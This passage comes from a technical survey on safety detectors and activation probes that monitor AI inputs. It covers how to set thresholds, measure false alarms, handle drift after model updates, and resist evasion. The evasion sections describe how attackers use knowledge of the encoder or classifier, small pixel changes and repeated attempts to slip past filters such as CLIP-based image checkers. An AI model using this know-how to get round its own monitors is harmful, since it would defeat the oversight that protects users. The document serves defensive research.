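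AUC = Φ(d/√2), false positive rate = Φ(−t), recall = Φ(d − t)

| AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

If scores for forbidden and allowed inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would miss more than three quarters of forbidden inputs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Real scores are not exactly normal, and recall at low false positive rates depends on the extreme scores, where the normal approximation is least reliable. A developer therefore has to measure recall directly at the intended false positive rate.

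Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict from an AI agent's activations whether it will carry out an injected instruction in text it has just read. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, with ten attempts per task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the injected instruction at least once. Part of the gap between the two results comes from counting tasks instead of attempts, but a service has to review or block whole tasks.

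A change can lower a detector's AUC but improve its performance at the chosen threshold. In a test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and the same approach failed when Gao aimed for 5%.

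### Why a cosine of 0.8 is not a probability of 80%

A cosine measures the angle between two embeddings, so it does not by itself show how often inputs with that score are forbidden. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 in one model and 0.189 in another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted from 17.5% to 84.5% of all pairs, depending on the model. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well.

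Calibration converts such scores into a meaningful scale. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the raw score. The developer fits a and b to labelled examples that played no part in building the detector, which amounts to logistic regression with a single input. Suppose the fit for one model gives a = 40 and b = −32. A cosine of 0.8 then corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a cosine of 0.85 to 88%. If another model's fit gives a = 20 and b = −6, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to more than 99.99%.

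Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbours wherever their labels are out of order. If six examples in ascending order have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so averaging them gives fitted probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data. Here it assigns a probability of 100% based on only two examples.

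Neither method can improve a poor ranking, because neither reverses the order of two scores, but they can make a threshold mean the same thing across models. Tacheny fitted both methods and a third curve to human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between score and rating was 0.04 to 0.36 before calibration and 0.01 to 0.04 after. On two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, the gap after calibration was 0.06 to 0.14. For one model, calibration increased the gap on one of these datasets from 0.04 to 0.11.

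OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a deployed filter from 2024 with scores that OpenAI calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match each category. Such a likelihood also depends on how common forbidden content is. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an input is forbidden = (how much likelier its score is for forbidden inputs) × (odds before seeing the score)

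Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a balanced dataset, and a request gets a probability of 99%. The odds are 99 to 1, so the request's score is 99 times as likely for a forbidden request as for a permitted one. If only one request in 100,000 is forbidden in real traffic, the odds become 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. With Platt scaling, the developer can correct for this by subtracting log 99,999, about 11.5, from b. This works only if the scores within each class are distributed as they were in the calibration dataset.

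### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 90 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Only 90 of 10,090 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate,

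share of correct alarms = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught all 100 harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only to 1.0%. For this reason, the Gemini study weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on whether the service blocks those requests or passes them to a second classifier.

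Test sets usually hide the problem because about half of their examples are forbidden. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.4% of one email filter's alarms were correct when about half the emails were phishing or spam, but 77.6% were correct in a simulation where that share was 2%. With the same error rates and one bad email in 100,000, about 0.2% of alarms would be correct.

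### Choosing the threshold from permitted inputs

Since false alarms on permitted inputs make up most of the total, a developer can set the threshold from permitted inputs alone. The developer scores a sample of them and sets the threshold at the quantile that leaves only a tolerable share of the scores above it.

Conformal prediction turns this into a method with a guarantee. Given the scores of n permitted inputs, it assigns a new input the value

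p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p is at or below the target rate α. With 999 stored scores and a target of 1%, it flags an input if at most nine of them are as high as the input's own score. If a new permitted input comes from the same source as the stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of being in the top ten is therefore 1%. Ties can only lower this chance.

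The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the stored inputs and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities. The developer must also finish building the detector before collecting the stored scores. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector, but it covers only false alarms, so a detector that catches almost nothing can satisfy it. The p-value isn't the probability that the input is permitted.

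Bista and colleagues tested the method on emails with a target false alarm rate of 1% and 2,000 stored scores from legitimate emails. When Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability of phishing, replacing a threshold set on ordinary validation data with the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they consider unusable.

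These large changes came mostly from coarse scores. Claude produced only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10, so there were few places to put a threshold, and isotonic regression could not add any. A fine-tuned BERT classifier produced 1,176 distinct values, and its false alarms fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%. Cosines and probe scores also take many distinct values, so a conformal threshold for them will often be close to an ordinary one, and its main advantage is the guarantee.

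### How many permitted inputs a low error rate requires

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. When Bista and colleagues used only 100 stored scores with the BERT classifier, the false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Some of the thresholds therefore produced false positive rates above the 1% target.

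A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can test it on fresh permitted inputs. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Permitted inputs needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

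If a detector raises no alarms on 3,000 permitted inputs, its false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.1%, which could still mean almost 10,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. With three alarms in the same sample, the upper limit would be about 0.26%. These limits assume that the inputs are independent, so ten paraphrases of one question count for little more than one input.

The same formula gives the smallest sample from which a developer can set a threshold with 95% confidence. One of Gao's tests had 23 permitted cases. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so Gao set no threshold. A small sample can also force the threshold so high that the detector loses a lot of recall. Another test, on high-stakes requests, had 69 permitted cases, which was enough for a 5% limit only if the threshold was the highest of the 69 scores. At that threshold, the detector raised false alarms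 on 0.7% of permitted inputs but caught only 64% of the high-stakes ones, despite an AUC of 0.957.

Unlabeled real traffic can supply the large samples needed to measure low false-positive rates. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 will usually contain none. For a target rate of 0.1%, only the 30 highest scores affect the threshold, and a person can check those. Recall is harder to measure because the sample usually has no harmful requests to test on.

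### Several thresholds at once

Stable Diffusion's checker compares each picture with 17 forbidden concepts. If each threshold separately flags 0.1% of permitted pictures and the errors are independent, the share of permitted pictures flagged is

1 − 0.999¹⁷ = 1.7%

In 10 million permitted pictures, that would be about 170,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The errors probably aren't independent, since a picture that is close to "nsfw" may also be close to other sexual terms. The combined rate would be 0.1% if all the false alarms fell on the same pictures and 1.7% if they never overlapped. The real rate lies somewhere in this range, but it can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

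The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks of one task. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per check has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. An AI agent may take many more than ten steps to complete a task.

One remedy is to allow each concept a lower false-alarm rate. To keep the total below 0.1%, each of the 17 thresholds could flag at most 0.006% of permitted pictures, and confirming that rate would take about 51,000 permitted pictures without an alarm. It is easier to calibrate the thresholds together. For each permitted picture, the developer finds the largest amount by which any cosine exceeds its threshold (or the smallest shortfall, if none does), then shifts all 17 thresholds by the same amount until only 0.1% of pictures are flagged. This measures the combined false-alarm rate directly, including any overlap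 between concepts, and about 3,000 fresh permitted pictures without an alarm are enough to confirm it.

### When the traffic changes

A change in traffic breaks exchangeability. Bista and colleagues show that the false positive rate is then at most α + ε, where α is the target rate and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of permitted inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a target of 0.1% and an ε of 1%, the limit is 1.1%, or 11 times the target. This is the worst case, but the lower the target, the smaller the change that can push the rate to many times the target.

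A threshold set on curated prompts can produce too many false positives on prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false positives on curated instructions flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. The curated instructions had lower scores than the real prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Setting it on real users' prompts brought the rate closer to 5%.

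In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains and tested each probe on the other 19. The probes ranked examples almost as well in new domains, with average AUC falling from 0.952 to 0.943, but their thresholds were less reliable. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain typically produced 7% in another, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. Platt scaling also transferred poorly, with the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency rising from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains.

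A conformal threshold can also meet its target on average but miss it badly on particular tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports this for probes that judge whether a model's answer is correct. With a target false positive rate of 30%, the average rate was 25%, but the 80th percentile was 47%. The thresholds also rejected many correct answers, because the probe's learned direction no longer suited the task.

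Recalibrating a threshold can correct for a shift in scores, but it can't fix a detector that has become less reliable at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests. On 70 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request with matching topics and framing, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the original thresholds flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still had an error of 23% to 33%.

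### Reusing a probe on a successor model

The model can also change while the inputs stay the same. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, one from the Llama 3.1 family and three from the Qwen2.5 family. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples produced with its larger R1 model.

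On the base models, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of XSTest prompt left out of their training data. On the successor models, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on these prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. But the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

A probe can survive such a rotation because its score is w · x + b. If a successor's activation is x + v, the new score is

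w · (x + v) + b = w · x + b + w · v

If v is perpendicular to w, then w · v = 0 and the score stays the same. The direction between the class averages can therefore rotate without affecting the probe. For example, suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and the difference between the averages changes from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine between the two differences is 0.64, so the direction has rotated by about 50 degrees. But the average scores of the two classes are still 0.8 apart, and if the scores within each class are as spread out as before, the probe works equally well.

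If the probe's w lies along the old direction and the new direction is at an angle θ to it, the distance between the average scores shrinks to cos θ times its original value. A rotation of 35 degrees leaves 82% of that distance. For normally distributed scores, this would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.89.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may therefore have been perpendicular to w, though Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four model families. Distillation also caused similar rotations in 38 control directions, which were based on labels such as whether a prompt began with "How". The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC, so a developer has to test the probe directly.

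### Good ranking with a failed threshold

The thresholds in the same study were much less reliable than the ranking. At their default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts, up from the 29% to 42% mentioned earlier, even though the AUC had held up.

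The equation for the new score suggests a possible reason. If distillation adds roughly the same v to every activation, every score moves by roughly w · v. The ranking stays the same, but more prompts may exceed the threshold. Tsatsos did not test this explanation.

A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these had lower scores. Overfitting may have contributed, since the probes in this comparison were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights tends to give its training examples extreme scores. If the threshold was based on those scores, it was too high even for new XSTest prompts. A developer can avoid this by setting the threshold on examples that weren't used to train the probe.

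### Updates that make probes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found less stable rankings than Tsatsos did. Duan trained probes on two open chat models and updated the models in up to 12 ways, leaving the probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and left the AUC below 0.70 in about one case in seven.

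The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusal. A small drop in AUC could accompany a larger loss of recall. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Several differences between the two studies might explain the gap. Tsatsos chose the layer where the classes were easiest to separate and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan read only the last token, at six fixed layers. The fine-tuning data also differed, and some of Duan's updates trained the models specifically to handle personal information differently. Tsatsos's result is therefore a reason to try an old probe on a new model, but it doesn't justify relying on the probe without testing it on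 that model.

Stale probes can often be repaired. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the updated models usually still contained the information. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the old probe Ax instead of the new activation x. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 stale cases, although a case only had to regain half of the lost AUC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired. The developer still needs to check the threshold after a repair.

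### What to remeasure, and how often

A change to the model should trigger new measurements before the updated model goes into use. Bista and colleagues recommend rescoring fresh permitted inputs and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning but considers quick checks sufficient for quantization. Together with the results on traffic, this suggests the following:

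| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Quantization | A quick check of AUC, recall and false positive rate |
| Fine-tuning, distillation or a new model version | AUC and recall on labelled examples, then a new threshold from fresh permitted inputs |
| A new system prompt or prompt format | The false positive rate and recall with that prompt or format in place |
| New users, languages or products | The false positive rate on a sample of the new traffic, and recall on forbidden examples that resemble it |
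| A new policy | The labels first, then everything that depends on them |

Traffic also changes gradually, so a service needs continuous checks. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the total alarm rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate. In the example with 10 million requests a day, the detector normally raises about 10,090 alarms a day, give or take about 100 by chance. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, it would raise about 1,000 more, and the service could notice within a day. A service with 10,000 requests a day would expect only about ten false alarms a day. It might need a week to notice a 50% increase, so it should compare weekly totals instead of daily ones.

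The alarm rate barely depends on recall. If the detector in the example stopped catching harmful requests, daily alarms would fall from 10,090 to 10,000, which is within the normal variation. The service therefore has to measure recall by regularly running known harmful examples through the detector. With 200 independent examples, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would mean about 20 more misses, while chance typically shifts the number of misses by about four. The service can rerun the same examples to check the effect of a model update, but it has to add new ones to check whether the detector still catches the kinds of harmful request that people are sending.

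## Inputs changed on purpose to avoid detection

The fifth premise is that detection still works when people try to avoid it. Most of the error rates so far come from inputs that nobody wrote to avoid detection. Someone who wants to get past a detector can look for its rare mistakes, so a low miss rate on ordinary forbidden requests may offer little protection. For example, the selected Gemini probe missed more than 40% of the requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

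### The distance to the threshold

Take a linear detector that flags a vector x when w · x + b is above 0. Adding a change δ to the vector moves the score by w · δ. For a change of a given length, this product is largest when δ points along w or directly against it, and its size is then |w| |δ|. To bring a positive score down to 0, the change therefore needs

|w| |δ| ≥ w · x + b, or |δ| ≥ (w · x + b) / |w|

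For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the smallest change to x that reaches the threshold has a length equal to the margin (how far the score is above the threshold) divided by the length of w. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the margin is 20 and w has length 5, so the smallest change has length 4. It moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no shorter change can alter a linear classifier's decision.

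A high score alone doesn't mean an input is far from the threshold. Multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies every score by 10, but the distance in the example is still 4.

For a cosine detector, the distance to the threshold depends on angles. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.25 with the concept vector, and the threshold is 0.19, as it is for some concepts in the Stable Diffusion checker. These cosines correspond to angles of 75.5 and 79.0 degrees, so the nearest point on the threshold cone is sin(3.5°) away, or about 6% of the vector's length.

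### Worst-case changes and random noise

Suppose w has 4,096 equal weights and length 1, so each weight is 1/64, and no coordinate of x may change by more than 0.01. If every coordinate changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the total shift is

4,096 × 0.01 × 1/64 = 0.64

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel. The typical shift is then √4,096 × 0.01 × 1/64 = 0.01, which is 64 times smaller.

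For a forbidden input with a margin of 0.05, only about one random change in 3.5 million would cross the threshold. A coordinated change could cross it by altering each coordinate by less than 0.001, a tenth of the allowed 0.01. Testing a detector with image noise or accidental typos therefore helps estimate ordinary errors but reveals very little about errors caused on purpose.

The gap depends on how the weight in w is distributed. In general, the worst-case shift is 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the typical random shift is 0.01 times the length of w. The two would be equal if all the weight were on one coordinate. When the weight is spread over thousands of coordinates, many tiny changes can add up.

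### Why the bound does not apply to the input

The distance to the threshold is a distance between vectors, but a user can change only the text or picture. The encoder lies in between and can magnify small changes. If it never stretches a change by more than a factor L, the change to the input must have a length of at least

(w · x + b) / (L |w|)

With a distance of 0.06 in the vector space and L = 10, the guarantee only covers input changes of up to 0.006. L is hard to determine for a deep network. If each of 24 layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5, multiplying these factors gives an upper limit of about 17,000 for L. Real changes may never be stretched that much, since the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Cohen and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks.

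Experiments confirm this magnification. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed each colour value in a picture by at most 2 on the usual 0–255 scale, a change people can't see. The original CLIP's average accuracy across 13 image datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

A small change to an activation may have no corresponding text, because a prompt consists of whole tokens and can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A short distance to the threshold in the vector space therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone can cross it with a real prompt.

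### Different inputs with nearly the same embedding

The version of CLIP in the Stable Diffusion checker reduces a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 768. For small changes to the picture, the encoder behaves approximately like a matrix with 768 rows and 150,528 columns. In this approximation, at least 149,760 independent directions of change leave the embedding unchanged.

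Developers want embeddings to ignore some changes, because a filter should treat two copies of a photograph alike even if one is slightly brighter. This becomes a problem when two pictures have nearly the same embedding but mean different things to people. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, produced pictures that look like noise but whose embeddings in ordinary CLIP resemble those of real photographs. When they used the same method with an encoder trained to resist small deliberate changes, the pictures looked much more like the photographs.

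If two inputs have the same embedding, no threshold, concept vector or classifier that uses only that embedding can tell them apart. To distinguish them, the developer has to change the encoder or add a detector that uses other information.

### What the attacker knows

Someone who knows w can tell which direction in the vector space lowers the score fastest. If they also have the encoder, they can work out how small changes to an input would affect the score. If a service keeps its model private but returns exact scores, users can still see whether a change moved an input closer to the threshold, and by how much. A verdict of "allowed" or "blocked" reveals at most one bit of information.

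Croce and colleagues tested LAION's CLIP-based detector, which recognised 99.6% of unaltered unsafe pictures. When an attacker changed each colour value by up to 8 steps, the detector recognised 28.2% if the attacker knew only the public CLIP encoder, and none if the attacker also knew the classifier on top of it.

A detector's details are also hard to keep secret. Researchers recovered most of the Stable Diffusion checker's hidden concepts within months, and many services build on encoders that anyone can download. Even someone who sees only whether each input was blocked can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. A service therefore has good reason to withhold scores and to count blocked attempts per account, since a long series of them is itself evidence that someone is trying to avoid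 detection.

### Training encoders on worst-case changes

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly looks for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the model to withstand it. Schlarmann and colleagues apply this to CLIP's image encoder. If φ₀ is the original encoder, φ the new one and x a training picture, their method, FARE, reduces

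loss = largest value of |φ(z) − φ₀(x)|² over all allowed changed versions z of x

This pulls the embedding of the worst altered picture back to where the original CLIP placed the unaltered one. It needs no labels, and existing concept vectors should remain roughly usable because the new encoder imitates the old one. Training took about 0.2% of the computation needed for CLIP itself. These are the average accuracies on the 13 datasets, as percentages:

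| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Changes of up to 2 steps | Changes of up to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained with up to 2 steps | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE, trained with up to 4 steps | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The gain is large, but the more robust encoder loses 12 points on unaltered pictures and still gets about two thirds of the most heavily altered ones wrong.

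Replacing the encoder also means setting the thresholds again. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between a picture x and a text changes by at most 2|φ(x) − φ₀(x)| / |φ₀(x)|, where φ₀ is the old encoder and φ is the new one. If the new embedding differs from the old one by 5% of the old one's length, the cosine could change by up to 0.1, while the thresholds in the Stable Diffusion checker all lie within a range of 0.04.

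Croce and colleagues tested encoders of this type in a detector that compares a picture with 1,500 stored examples (neutral, suggestive and pornographic) and gives it the class of the nearest one. With ordinary CLIP, the detector recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures when they were unaltered, but only 4.2% after changes of up to 8 steps. With the robust encoder, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%. The robust encoder did about as well as ordinary CLIP on unaltered pictures, perhaps because telling pornography from neutral pictures is easier than many of the 13 classification tasks. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored examples, so an attacker who knew both might lower the 75.0%.

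Deliberate changes can also cause false alarms. When safe pictures were changed to look unsafe, the share that the robust detector recognised as safe fell from 88.6% to 50.6%. Someone could use such changes to get another person's pictures blocked or to overwhelm human reviewers.

Later work has improved the trade-off without removing it. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on a million captioned pictures from the web, using CLIP's own contrastive loss. On a smaller CLIP model, changes of one step reduced the original encoder's average accuracy to 2.4%, FARE's to 22.1% and the new encoder's to 38.4%. On unaltered pictures, the original encoder's accuracy was 62.0%, FARE's was 59.5% and the new encoder's was 55.8%. With changes of four steps, four times the limit used in training, the new encoder's accuracy was only 5.9%.

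The same comparison shows that a weak test can be misleading. One competing defence had an accuracy of about 38% under two kinds of attack and 0.07% under a third. A developer who had tested it against only the first two would have considered it one of the best defences available.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that requiring a new encoder to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They trained a vision-language model around encoders that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on pictures and captions. Under strong attacks, its accuracy on questions about pictures was on average 11.7 points higher than with encoders that had to stay close to CLIP. Adversarial training of the whole model made the results worse if it started from ordinary CLIP.

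A filter that uses a robust encoder needs new concept vectors or a way to translate between that encoder's embedding space and CLIP's. Malik and colleagues trained a linear map from robust encoders' outputs to CLIP's embeddings. When the encoders had been trained at large scale, the mapped embeddings could still be used to classify pictures from descriptions, and they still resisted small changes. Encoders trained only on labelled ImageNet pictures did much worse.

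Prompt filters have a similar problem with text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adapted FARE to CLIP's text encoder. On a news classification task in which an attacker could change one character, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random character changes raised it by 9.9 points, about half as much, as one might expect given that random changes are usually less damaging than worst-case ones. Only models with robust versions of both encoders withstood attacks on both pictures and text.

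### What randomized smoothing certifies

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a stronger search may find changes that the developer's tests missed. Randomized smoothing does offer one. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common verdict. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed verdict, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability of the more common verdict and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. The theorem works for any classifier, however complicated, because it depends only on how the classifier behaves under noise. The developer estimates p from samples, so there is a small chance, 0.1% in their experiments, that the certificate is wrong.

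Smoothing doesn't help if the noise is added directly to a linear probe's input activations, because the smoothed probe classifies them the same way as the original and the certified distance is again the margin divided by |w|. For the certificate to cover changes to the picture, the noise must be added to the picture itself, before the encoder. For example, *Interpretable but Fragile?*, a 2026 study of classifiers that use named concepts, applies smoothing to internal vectors and concept scores, so its certificates cover changes to those but not to the original input.

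On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The radius is the length of the whole change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values in a picture by two steps out of 255 gives a length of about 3.0. People can't see a change like that, but the certified accuracy against it in the table is only 12%. Real attacks may do less damage than the guarantee allows for.

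Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with minimal loss, which would make certificates much more practical.

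A certificate guarantees only that the detector's verdict stays the same for changes within the certified radius. Rotating a picture or replacing its background can easily exceed that radius. Smoothing can also certify a mistake if the detector wrongly accepts a forbidden picture. *Position* (2025) states in its title that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security". *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise is not well defined for text because tokens are discrete, so certificates for prompts need a different kind of randomness.

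Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, offer a guarantee closer to what a similarity detector needs. They average an encoder's output over noisy copies of a picture. If S is (1 + the average cosine between noisy and clean embeddings)/2, then after any change of length at most ε, the cosine between the smoothed embedding and the original clean one is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

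With an average cosine of 0.9 and ε equal to half of σ, the guarantee is 0.75, which allows the embedding to turn by up to 41 degrees. In the earlier example, only 3.5 degrees separated a flagged picture from the threshold, so a useful guarantee would have to be about 0.998. With the same ε and σ, that would require an average cosine under noise of about 0.9997. Guarantees of this kind are therefore more useful for choosing between well-separated classes than for protecting a low CLIP threshold.

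### Latent adversarial training

The worst possible prompt for a language model is hard to find, because prompts are discrete and there are far too many to search. Latent adversarial training searches among activations instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) look for a change of limited length to a model's activations that makes a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to give a safe answer despite that change. They apply these changes at four layers spread through the network.

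The tests on Llama 3 8B used direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The most successful of the six worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after refusal training with latent adversarial training added. The added training also covered changes to the model's token embeddings, so the drop from 14% to 7% isn't due to changes in deeper layers alone. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. In the Llama 2 experiments, a method that searched for damaging prompts needed over 700 times as much computation as latent adversarial training.

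This fine-tuning makes the model harder to misuse, but it doesn't make a probe on the model more accurate. Like other fine-tuning, it may make an existing probe out of date.

A developer could apply the same idea to a linear probe without any search. The worst change of length r lowers a forbidden example's score by exactly r|w|, where w is the probe's weight vector, and raises a permitted example's score by the same amount. Training on the shifted scores favours a boundary that is farther from the examples on both sides. Choosing r is difficult because nobody knows in advance which changes to the activations real prompts can produce.

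### Detectors that make different mistakes

Combining detectors helps if an input that fools one usually fails to fool the other. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of forbidden inputs, and the system raises an alarm if either one does. If their misses are independent, the system misses 4%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, it misses

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

*Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes on a language model were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read its text. It also reports that the probes were more robust under adversarial pressure, whatever level of access the attacker had. Combining the two is therefore promising, but errors that are uncorrelated on ordinary inputs can become correlated when someone looks for inputs that fool both detectors.

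Croce and colleagues combined LAION's detector with their robust one, leaving out the suggestive class. The last column shows results after changes of up to 8 steps by someone who knew the encoder but not the rest of the detector:

| Detector | Safe pictures recognised | Unsafe pictures recognised | Altered unsafe pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
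| Both | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The combination missed 9% of the altered unsafe pictures, about half as many as the robust detector alone. But it raised false alarms on unaltered safe pictures to 10.4%, from 1.8% with LAION's detector. That rate is too high for a filter used alone, though not for the first stage of a cascade. When safe pictures were altered to look unsafe, the combination classified only 9.3% of them as safe, since a false alarm from either detector can be enough to flag a picture.

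### Keeping monitors out of training

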